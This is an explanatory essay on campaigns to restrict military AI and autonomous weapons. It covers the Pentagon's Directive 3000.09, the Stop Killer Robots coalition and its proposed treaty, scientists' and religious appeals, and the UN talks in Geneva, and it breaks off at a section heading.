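# Public campaigns on military AI and their influence on government policy

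## What the campaigns want and how public pressure reaches governments

Military AI covers the software that armed forces use to find, choose or attack targets, as well as software for routine work such as logistics and paperwork. Since 2012, human rights groups, technology workers, consumers and broadcasters have campaigned for governments to limit it. They began with weapons that choose their own targets. Some have since moved on to AI companies' contracts with armed forces, and others want to stop companies from building more advanced AI at all. Over the same period, governments have bought more military AI, written some rules for it and discussed a treaty in Geneva. It is hard to tell whether the campaigns caused any of those rules, especially when people use one name for several technologies.

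### Three technologies that campaigns run together

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call these weapons killer robots. The Israeli Harpy, an old example, is a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. A person chooses the area and the launch time, but not the specific radar it attacks. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, interprets official US policy as currently authorising no offensive fully autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon has never said so directly. Tan suggests that Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, might eventually produce such a weapon.

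A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions for a human, who makes the formal decision. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, for example, gathers satellite images, drone video and other data into one display and marks possible targets, and an officer decides whether to strike. Critics of such systems worry mainly that an officer with a few seconds per target will approve whatever the system proposes.

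The Pentagon now also wants general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, on its classified networks, though their makers did not build them for war. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from June 2026, describes such models sifting data and helping troops identify likely targets in the war with Iran, and relays reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Used this way, Claude is decision support. But the label "general-purpose model" doesn't specify a use, and the same model could draft a memo, search through citizens' data or, with enough engineering around it, steer a weapon.

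These distinctions matter when a campaign chooses a remedy. According to NOTUS, early in the Iran war US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled a military facility. If people approved that strike, even a perfect treaty against autonomous weapons would not have prevented it.

Campaigners don't always distinguish between the technologies. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) opens with the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's contract terms and turns directly to the governments then meeting in Geneva about autonomous weapons. The two are linked because one of Anthropic's terms concerned fully autonomous weapons. But the other concerned mass surveillance of Americans, which an arms treaty would not address, and a contract binds only the supplier and the customer. Some strategists also blur the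 distinction. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software-run "kill chain", the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If governments adopted this proposal, the rules for autonomous weapons would cover much of what is now considered decision support.

Even the core definition leaves some cases unclear. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has chosen. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a specific tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether a person chose those targets and who is responsible for a mistake.

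### What campaigners ask for

A policy ask is the specific act a campaign wants from a government. The oldest ask is for a treaty. The Stop Killer Robots coalition wants a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations have appealed for regulation or a ban. Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up an agreement.

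A country can pass a national law without other countries' consent, and Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the United States to pass one as well as to work for a treaty. A law would also last longer than an internal policy, which a president can order the Pentagon to rewrite within weeks. But a law does not necessarily restrain the military. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft provisions that would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into statute. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the same draft largely endorsed such weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

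Contract and procurement limits are narrower and quicker. A supplier can refuse certain uses of its product, or a government can write conditions into what it buys. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has held that suppliers must accept all lawful uses of their AI, and Anthropic's refusal set off the contract dispute of that spring. The weakness of these limits is that a government can switch suppliers if it dislikes one company's terms.

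The most sweeping demand is for governments to halt the development of more advanced AI, regardless of who would use it. Groups such as PauseAI and the weekly podcast *Warning Shots* take this approach, and military use is one of their several concerns. A halt would deny armies the next generation of models but wouldn't change today's weapons. People who want a halt gain little from a contract clause, while treaty campaigners may not object to more capable AI as long as it doesn't choose whom to kill.

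### How pressure travels

In a democracy, the public most obviously influences policy by putting pressure on lawmakers as voters. This depends on salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they vote, buy or contact officials, as distinct from what they tell pollsters. A large majority against killer robots gives a senator little reason to act if the issue doesn't change anyone's vote. Lawmakers can also act without public pressure. On 12 June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would contain the risks if it revised its autonomous-weapons policy in a way that shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The following week, Gallego told NOTUS that he had received no answer. An administration can ignore a letter much more easily than it can ignore the budget or the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that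 sets defence policy.

Campaigners also reach governments through diplomats. They brief delegations, particularly those from smaller states with few arms specialists, and supply wording that a friendly government can propose. Besides the CCW, diplomats meet at the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, for which a commission of experts reported in September 2025. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, summarises the commission's advice that humans should be responsible from design through to use and that AI should never be allowed to authorise a nuclear strike. The paper is pessimistic about the chances, and compares advocacy for such ideals to "screaming into the void" given Washington's current policy.

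Employees and customers can put pressure on a government only through a company. Employees can sign letters, leak information, refuse work or resign. Customers can cancel, as ChatGPT users did in the 2026 QuitGPT boycott. Either group can change what an army does only if the company withholds something the army wants and the army has no good substitute. Many campaigns meet the first condition but not the second. Employees have an advantage over customers because losing a few hundred engineers with scarce skills hurts a company far more than losing a few hundred subscribers.

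Moral authorities such as popes, Nobel laureates, the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General can make a demand respectable, so officials find it harder to dismiss as activism. They have no votes or labour to withhold, however, and their influence has limits. The Secretary-General's *New Agenda for Peace* called in 2023 for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but no such treaty exists.

### Five levels of influence

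Campaigners tend to count any movement as success, and sceptics tend to count nothing short of a ban. It is more useful to ask how far the movement went:

1. Public attention: the press covers the issue and people outside the field have heard of it.
2. A place on the official agenda: a legislature holds hearings, a UN body opens talks, a minister has to answer questions.
3. A government's stated position: it declares what it favours or opposes.
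4. A written rule: a law, treaty, directive or contract term that binds somebody.
5. Changed conduct: armed forces build, buy or use something differently from how they otherwise would have.

A case does not have to go through these steps in order. The Pentagon, for example, had a written rule on autonomous weapons for over a decade before the general public noticed it.

Changed conduct is the level that matters most, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to see. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covered an October 2026 study by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects that use AI did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked which weapons had gone through the Pentagon's special review for autonomous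 systems, officials repeatedly declined to say, so outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever stopped anything.

The fact that a level has been reached also doesn't show that a campaign caused it. Crediting a campaign requires some idea of what the government would have done anyway, and governments act for many reasons at once, such as new technology, a war, a rival's programme or a bureaucratic deadline. Campaigns also gather around issues where policy is already shifting. The participants' own accounts don't settle much, because campaigners need results to show their donors and officials rarely like to admit that a petition influenced them. For example, the REAIM commission recommended the nuclear bar in September 2025, and it was in the Senate committee's draft nine months later. The recommendation may not have been the cause, because four members of Congress, from both parties,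 had sought the same thing in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association.

Dates alone are weak evidence that a campaign changed policy, and the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons shows how badly they can mislead. Stronger evidence would be a draft whose wording changed after officials met campaigners, private papers that give the reason for a decision, or a similar government that faced no pressure and did nothing.

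### Directive 3000.09 and "Losing Humanity"

The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop the attack or get further input from the operator.

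Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, it needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman. If an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially, the process starts over. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, as are certain operator-supervised systems that fire at equipment to defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

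The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, although a defence official told NOTUS in 2026 that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy. The senior review would make little sense if a person had to approve each attack, since it exists to vet weapons that pick targets without a person. The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". Tan cites a 2016 statement to the UN in which the US called the vagueness deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the setting. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", by which they mean that a person understands, decides on and can stop each use of force, and answers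 for it. Tan finds that phrase just as ambiguous. The directive binds only the Defense Department, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objects that it leaves out the CIA, law enforcement and border control.

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity*, the report that brought killer robots to wide public notice, on 19 November 2012. It called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, is dated two days later, 21 November. The dates alone do not show that the Pentagon hurried out the directive in response to the report.

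*Losing Humanity* drew public attention, but it can't have prompted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, which followed two days later. A working group led by Scharre, then an official, drafted the policy (Scharre 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*), and no working group drafts, clears and signs a 15-page weapons policy in two days. Official interest also predated the report. According to a notice from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had urged greater use of autonomy that summer. The policy also differed from what Human Rights Watch wanted, since it set up a procedure for granting permission rather than a prohibition. A slower kind of influence is still possible, because academics had been arguing about killer robots in print for years and some of the drafters may well have read them.

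The January 2023 revision of the US Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons also followed campaigning, in this case ten years of it, but campaigning does not appear to have caused it. The official in charge told Breaking Defense that the revision was due to "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy", because the department has to renew its directives every ten years. An official would say that in any case, but the text supports the explanation. Breaking Defense found that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch concluded that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. If campaigners had influenced the drafters, the text would probably have moved at least some way towards what they wanted.

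The directive is being revised again, largely under pressure from people who want weapons sooner. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, explain the military complaint that armies gain from retraining a model on fresh battlefield data, but the testing required for a review can take longer than the supplier needs to build the next version. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that review runs alongside development, and they think it unwise to compromise on legal compliance. The 90 days ended on 3 September. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still described the existing review as a current requirement, so the 2023 text appears to have remained in force after the deadline.

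## The Stop Killer Robots coalition and its proposed treaty

When Human Rights Watch called for a ban in *Losing Humanity*, it had already helped to found a coalition to campaign for one. On 19 October 2012, representatives of seven non-governmental organisations (NGOs) met in New York and agreed to set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now simply Stop Killer Robots. According to the campaign's *First year of campaigning*, they came from Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada, the British weapons-law group Article 36, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences (a forum for scientists who work on disarmament) and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Academic experts had founded the robot arms control committee in 2009, three years before the larger disarmament groups took up the issue.

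The coalition launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. A "friendly" robot crossed Parliament Square handing out bumper stickers, and campaigners delivered a letter to the British government. Stop Killer Robots reported that in the letter they asked ministers to spell out their policy on fully autonomous weapons and to support a treaty banning them.

By the usual rules of campaigning, autonomous weapons were a poor choice of cause. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, point out that the weapons had no identifiable victims yet, that the case against them was too complicated for a catchy message, and that no government had offered to sponsor a treaty. Some respected humanitarians even thought robots might spare civilians by making fewer mistakes than soldiers. Two other weapons campaigns, on nuclear arms and on explosives in populated areas, were already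 competing for money and attention.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen explain the choice largely through careers. The people who had won treaties on landmines and cluster munitions knew one another, had skills that suited this kind of work, and stood to gain from being the first to claim a new issue. This explanation fits Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada, which had both worked on the earlier bans, but it fits the robot arms control committee less well, because its founders came from robotics, philosophy and law. Even if the campaigners had career reasons for starting, they may have been right about the weapons.

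### Members and money

The coalition had more than 60 member organisations by April 2018, according to its statement to diplomats in Geneva (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). It had 160 by May 2020 and, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, 301 in 76 countries by the end of 2025. These numbers are hard to interpret because Amnesty International and a small local peace group each count as one member. Avaaz, an online petition organisation with nearly 69 million members, joined in the year to March 2025, but presumably few of those members have thought much about autonomous weapons.

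Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition's work until 2021, and Mines Action Canada managed the coalition's money and staffing for several years. Since August 2025 the coalition has operated as an independent association in Geneva, where the treaty talks take place. A steering committee of nine member organisations sets the strategy and decides on grants and new members. Nicole van Rooijen, who previously worked for the Red Cross, became executive director in January 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* lists five staff and a consultant.

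The Geneva association's first accounts, covering August to December 2025, show income of about 1.2 million Swiss francs and spending of about 480,000. Media work was the largest expense, slightly ahead of staff. Most of the money came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, an umbrella body that passes on gifts from other donors. The accounts don't list those donors. Stop Killer Robots was concerned about depending on one channel, and its *Annual Report 2024* made finding more donors the priority for the following year.

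### The landmine and cluster munition precedents

The coalition's founders had two earlier treaties in mind. In the mid-1990s, governments discussed anti-personnel landmines in the CCW, but agreed only on restrictions because it works by consensus. Canada then invited countries that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one elsewhere. Only governments that supported the aim could vote, and a two-thirds majority was enough. They finished in 14 months and signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States took part but tried to weaken the text. Still, for many years afterwards, most countries outside the treaty avoided using or selling mines. Norway repeated the procedure for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after only 25 states had backed a declaration against them in the CCW. This led to a treaty in 2008.

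Campaigners learned from this that a broad coalition with a small steering committee can set the terms of a debate. They also learned that a few middle-sized countries can write a treaty without the great powers, and that a treaty that stigmatizes a weapon may restrain even countries that never sign it. When talks at the CCW stall, its members can negotiate elsewhere. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) reminded its activists that "we've been there before", and Lawfare noted that the campaign emulated the landmine movement "in ways large and small". *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, by lawyers at Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, draws on older treaties for usable wording.

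The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued against relying on this model in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020) because they thought the landmine analogy failed in several places. They are friendly critics. Sauer is a member of the robot arms control committee that co-founded the coalition, and in *Stepping back from the brink* he calls regulation of these weapons imperative and feasible.

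It is difficult to define exactly what a treaty on autonomous weapons would ban, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, whereas a landmine is a kind of object. A drone might fly under remote control one day and choose its own targets the next, with no visible difference. The campaigns against mines and cluster bombs also relied heavily on photographs of the many people those weapons had maimed. Autonomous weapons leave no characteristic wound, so even a confirmed victim would look like the victim of any other missile or drone.

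The legal case differs as well. Campaigners against mines could argue that a mine will never be able to tell a soldier from a child, but the same argument about autonomous weapons relies on a technical weakness that engineers might fix. Researchers had also persuaded governments that landmines were not very useful in war. That would be hard to do for a weapon that reacts faster than any human operator and keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Rosert and Sauer added that no government had taken the lead as Canada or Norway had.

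One precedent suggests that states can ban a weapon before it harms people. In 1995 the CCW prohibited lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before armies had widely adopted them. But people find blindness easy to imagine and dread, and the United States changed sides, adopting its own policy against using such lasers and then backing the ban. No major military power has done anything similar for autonomous weapons.

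Rosert and Sauer worried in 2020 that the phrase "killer robots" made the problem sound like science fiction, which allowed governments to call the talks premature. That concern is weaker now. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots could point to autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine, as it did in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). This makes it harder to say the weapons don't exist, but also harder to get rid of them, since governments would have to give up something that works rather than promise not to build it.

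### From a ban to the two-tier approach

At first the coalition sought mainly a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) described its aim as a "preemptive ban" on weapons that choose and attack their own targets. In 2018 it was still asking governments to prohibit the development, production and use of all fully autonomous weapons. Read literally, the 2015 wording would have outlawed the Israeli Harpy, which was already in service, and automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. Governments with such equipment could therefore keep disputing which weapons counted as "fully autonomous".

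The coalition's position shifted around 2019, when it published a list of treaty elements that included a duty to keep weapons under human control. In its *Policy Brief for CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems, 2-6 November*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots then asked governments whether some systems would be unacceptable in themselves and how people could keep meaningful control over the rest. By 2021, when Stop Killer Robots published *Stopping Killer Robots*, a guide for policy makers, this had become a full proposal, with a general duty of human control and prohibitions on some weapons. Diplomats call this combination of prohibition and regulation the two-tier approach.

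Rosert and Sauer had recommended three changes of strategy. Campaigners should argue from human dignity, an objection that better software can't remove, and talk less about whether machines can identify civilians. They should seek a positive duty of human control rather than a ban. And before giving up on the CCW, they should challenge its custom of deciding by consensus, which the convention doesn't strictly require. The coalition has since moved some way in all these directions. Rosert and Sauer noted that the campaign had already begun to embrace the duty of control, so the whole shift can't be credited to their article.

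The coalition's call for a legally binding instrument has attracted far more governments than its earlier call for a ban. The coalition counted 30 states that supported a ban in March 2020 and 130 that supported a legally binding instrument in August 2026. These figures measure different things, because a government can favour a treaty that regulates autonomous weapons and still want to keep most of its own. Fewer states, 76 as of September 2026, had declared themselves ready to start negotiating, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

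### The treaty, clause by clause

**Scope.** The treaty would cover every weapon that detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor data instead of a person's immediate command. *Our policies*, by Stop Killer Robots, explains that a person activates such a weapon, and for some time afterwards sensor processing determines which specific object it attacks and exactly when and where. The treaty's scope deliberately includes the Harpy and much else that the coalition doesn't want to ban, so that the treaty can at least regulate it. The coalition wants rules for police and border guards as well as armies.

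Decision-support systems fall outside this definition as long as a person decides on each strike. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) cites the decision-support systems that Israel reportedly used in Gaza as evidence of where the pursuit of speed leads, while acknowledging that they were not autonomous weapons. In 2025 the coalition widened its mandate to include AI-enabled targeting and decision support. The treaty remains its main aim, however, and the proposed text would still not cover those systems.

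The proposed treaty would **prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control**. These include weapons whose users can't limit where or for how long they operate, and weapons that could change their mission during an operation without a person's approval, such as by switching to a different type of target. The coalition sometimes uses the term "fully autonomous weapons" for only this group, which is much narrower than what the term covered in 2015.

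The treaty would **prohibit weapons that target people**, even when a careful operator has them under control, and this would protect soldiers as well as civilians. It is the most demanding clause, and in August 2026 the coalition complained that the draft text in Geneva still didn't address it. The prohibition depends on what the weapon is built to recognise, not on who it kills. It would cover a drone that recognises human bodies in order to attack infantry, but not one that recognises tanks, even though destroying a tank will kill its crew. Converting an anti-tank drone into an anti-infantry one might only require new software, which inspectors would struggle to detect.

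**Rules for everything else.** Any autonomous weapon that escapes both prohibitions would have to remain under meaningful human control. The coalition's 2024 submission sets four main conditions:

- the user understands well enough how the system functions;
- the system is predictable and reliable;
- the user understands the setting in which it will operate and how it will behave there;
- the user can limit its operation in time and space.

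The purpose is for a person to be able to anticipate the effects of an attack, judge them morally and legally, explain them afterwards and answer for them. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*, from an international alliance of civil society groups, adds some rules that governments might write to ensure this, such as requiring that weapons be tested before deployment and that an operator be able to step in and switch them off.

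None of these conditions requires a person to approve each target. A commander could send drones against a tank formation, within a set area and for a set time, and let them select which tanks to attack. In this respect, the regulatory part of the treaty is fairly similar to the Pentagon's directive, although the directive has no equivalent ban on targeting people.

The conditions also leave much undefined. "Sufficient" understanding could mean a two-day course or a degree in machine learning, and the coalition has not said whether a weapon may search for targets for ten minutes or ten hours. Tan's complaint about the vagueness of "meaningful human control" therefore has some merit. The coalition could fairly reply that governments would settle such details in negotiations, and that the conditions at least identify what they must settle.

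The coalition has changed its mind more than once about how to get a treaty negotiated. In 2024 it said progress in the CCW was impossible because some members didn't want a treaty, and it asked for negotiations through the UN General Assembly. In August 2026 it asked the CCW's November review conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. If members couldn't reach consensus, it recommended using Article 8 of the convention. Under that article, as the coalition describes it, any member can propose a negotiation, the Secretary-General asks the others for their views, and a conference goes ahead if a majority of at least 65 countries agrees. This is close to what Rosert and Sauer had suggested, since a single government couldn't prevent the conference from opening, though it could still refuse to join any resulting agreement.

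### Why the coalition says the treaty is needed

The coalition's central moral argument is against what it calls digital dehumanisation. It argues that a weapon that identifies a person from heat, shape or movement and then attacks reduces a human being to data. In a statement to UN talks in New York, Stop Killer Robots (2025) called this an "extreme form" of a wider problem, in which data about people becomes the basis for actions that harm them. On this view, even a machine that killed only lawful targets would wrong them, because nobody would have recognised them as people before they died.

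Someone who cares mainly about the number of dead will find the dignity argument hard to accept. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than frightened or vengeful soldiers do, a ban on using them against people would lead to more civilian deaths. The coalition doubts that they would kill fewer, and it expects bias in training data to do the most harm to groups that automated systems already treat badly. But that prediction could turn out to be false for a particular weapon. The coalition would then be left with the dignity argument, and I think the disagreement would be about whether it matters, to the dead or to anyone else, that a person made the decision.

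The coalition bases its legal argument on the fact that the laws of war place duties on people. An attacker has to distinguish fighters from civilians and judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. The coalition argues that a commander who doesn't know what a weapon will hit, or when, can't make that judgement. Governments that oppose a treaty answer that these duties already apply to every weapon, so an army that can't meet them with an autonomous weapon is already forbidden to use it. The coalition replies that a general duty lets each government decide for itself how much control is enough, and that only specific rules will set the same standard for all of them.

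The same gap in knowledge makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. If a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the operator, commander and programmer can each plausibly blame someone else. The operator didn't choose the bus, the commander relied on tests that the drone had passed, and the programmer never intended the error. The coalition would require every attack to have a human user who is morally and legally responsible for its effects. If that user lacked real control, they would just be someone to blame, which is why the proposal's conditions on understanding and predictability matter so much.

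Stop Killer Robots (2025) also warned the General Assembly's disarmament committee of an arms race and of a "quest for speed" that displaces human judgement. A greater advantage from speed makes a treaty more valuable, but it also makes any government less willing to go slowly while its rivals stay outside the treaty.

### How the coalition campaigns

The coalition directs most of its work at officials. It pays for campaigners to attend UN meetings, including 19 at the New York talks in May 2025, and gives delegations short papers on what to support and when. It also helps arrange meetings elsewhere. In April 2024 it supported a conference in Sierra Leone where West African governments called for a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations, the same combination the coalition proposes. This is better evidence of influence than timing alone, although the governments may already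 have agreed with the idea.

The coalition's research arm, Automated Decision Research, keeps a public record of the positions of all 193 UN members, Palestine and the Holy See on autonomous weapons. Diplomats can use it to identify allies, and it gives journalists the figures they often need, but those figures come from an interested party. In 2024 the coalition lobbied governments to send their views to the UN Secretary-General, and its researchers then reported that 47 of the 58 state submissions supported some form of prohibition or regulation. Governments that the coalition had encouraged to write were probably more sympathetic than the rest, so the proportion is weak evidence of what governments worldwide think.

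Members run the national campaigns, often with small grants from the coalition. Two rounds of grants in 2024 and early 2025 provided about $232,000 for work in 26 countries and several wider projects. In Spain, two academics from the campaign met the defence minister, Margarita Robles. In Paraguay, the digital rights group TEDIC turned its office into an exhibition on AI and automated violence, drew more than 200 visitors and secured another signature on the coalition's Parliamentary Pledge.

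Lawmakers who sign the pledge promise to urge their governments to negotiate a treaty. The coalition reported 132 signatories from 17 countries in its 2024 report and another 41 signatures during 2025. The signatories include lawmakers from France and Germany, which have large arms industries, but none from the United States, Russia, China, India or Israel. A politician risks very little by signing, and the coalition's annual reports don't attribute any change in government policy to a signature.

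Appeals to the general public are a smaller part of the coalition's work. In autumn 2024, campaigners held street actions in 11 cities before a UN vote and asked passers-by to sign a petition or contact their representatives. The coalition's TikTok videos reached 116,000 viewers in a year, a modest audience for a worldwide campaign. In 2025 it concentrated on LinkedIn because diplomats and disarmament specialists were moving there from Twitter. It has also commissioned opinion polls, but it seems mostly to cite public opinion to officials rather than try to make the issue decide people's votes.

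Stop Killer Robots also recruits people whom officials may listen to. Its Youth Network had 210 members in 53 countries at the end of 2025. That year, the coalition and the Italian fund manager Etica Funds launched a statement that investors could sign to back a treaty. The statement only supports the call for new law, although investors could in principle also refuse to fund arms companies.

### Scientists and "Slaughterbots"

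Some of the best-known appeals came from outside the coalition. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter against autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it (Sauer, 2016, *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*). The signatories described these weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. They expected the weapons to become cheap and common, because unlike nuclear bombs they need no rare materials, and so to end up with terrorists and dictators. They asked for a ban on *offensive* autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, which was a narrower request than the coalition's at the time. The letter mattered mainly because the signatories were experts, so officials could no longer assume that only people who didn't understand the technology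 were afraid of it.

The institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with advice from the AI scientist Stuart Russell, in November 2017. In the film, an executive on stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the head. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill senators and students.

Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon's working group on the 2012 directive, objected to the film in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepted that someone could build such a drone. But he argued that the mass killings in the film also required governments to mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, defences to fail, and terrorists to get military stocks and carry out a large coordinated attack. He found these assumptions doubtful at best and thought that frightening people with them was a bad way to make policy.

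Russell and three members of the institute replied in the same magazine. They argued that a weapon that needs no operators lets a few people attack a great many, so coordination is much less of an obstacle than before. They also said that states had a poor record of keeping small arms from spreading, and that a treaty could prevent the industrial production on which the scenario depended. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since Scharre was judging how likely the story was and the film's makers were asking what would happen if nobody prevented mass production. Cheap armed drones have since become ordinary weapons of war, which supports the makers' point about production, but that alone doesn't show that the rest of the scenario would follow.

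### The United Nations, the Red Cross and the Pope

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly asked governments to negotiate a binding treaty by 2026. UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* reports that they wanted "clear prohibitions and restrictions", which is again the two-tier approach. The Red Cross is particularly influential on this issue because governments treat it as the guardian of the laws of war. The coalition immediately adopted the 2026 deadline and repeated it in nearly everything it published.

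In 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric called for a finished treaty by 2026. When they renewed their call in August 2026, negotiations had not begun, and they urged governments only to use the November review conference to decide to start negotiating a treaty. In the text that the ICRC published, they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target humans on their own. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* notes that they did not ask for a blanket ban.

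In *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical, or teaching letter, that he presented on 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV wrote that people may not delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". Human Rights Watch welcomed this in *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) as a continuation of the church's long-held position. The coalition had drafted a letter to Leo in 2025 to encourage the Vatican's work on the issue, but it can hardly take credit for the encyclical, since Pope Francis had already spoken out on autonomous weapons in 2024.

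Leo addressed citizens and AI developers as well as governments. In *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, Cusimano Love (2026) reads the letter as a call for all of them to take part in decisions they might otherwise leave to technology elites. Some Catholics who work in defence were less comfortable. In *Balancing Morality and Lethality in Military AI*, two of them, Albert and Wiley (2026), look for a position that respects the sanctity of life and still preserves an American advantage in military AI.

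On 30 October, shortly before the Geneva conference, Leo wrote on X that AI "must be 'disarmed'" and encouraged the governments meeting there to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons (Silverman, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, 2026). The Holy See also takes part in the CCW, so it could put its demands in a formal paper. It asked for a moratorium, a binding treaty and a prohibition on autonomous weapons that select people as targets (InfoVaticana, *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas*, 2026). The coalition had failed to get that prohibition into the Geneva draft.

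## How governments responded at the United Nations

Governments took twelve years to produce the Geneva draft that disappointed the coalition and the Holy See. The parties to the CCW agreed in November 2013, seven months after the coalition's launch, to discuss autonomous weapons, and their experts first met in May 2014. At that informal meeting, specialists gave talks and diplomats asked questions, but nobody had authority to draft anything. In December 2016, the convention's Fifth Review Conference, which the parties hold every five years to take stock, set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The group has worked under a series of mandates since, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025).

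In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The principles are not binding, and almost any government could accept them without changing its plans. Campaigners hoped for more from the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. A coalition member reported in Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* that the conference ended without agreement after opposition, notably from Russia and the United States.

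In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted guidelines work on the same draft. The group's Dutch chair kept revising this "rolling text" from 2024 onwards. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In one week of March 2026 the number of such countries rose from over 40 to over 70 after a group of African states joined, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which monitors the talks. The chair warned during the March session that governments would be "overtaken" by technology if they waited, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters.

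The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after Russia and the United States insisted on cuts. According to Human Rights Watch, the experts removed references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the legal basis from all international law to the laws of war. This excludes human rights law, which makes it harder to cover the police. Predictability and reliability are central to the coalition's idea of human control. The report still described elements of a possible instrument, and treaty supporters took it to the Seventh Review Conference in November as the basis for a negotiation.

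### How one country can stop the other 127

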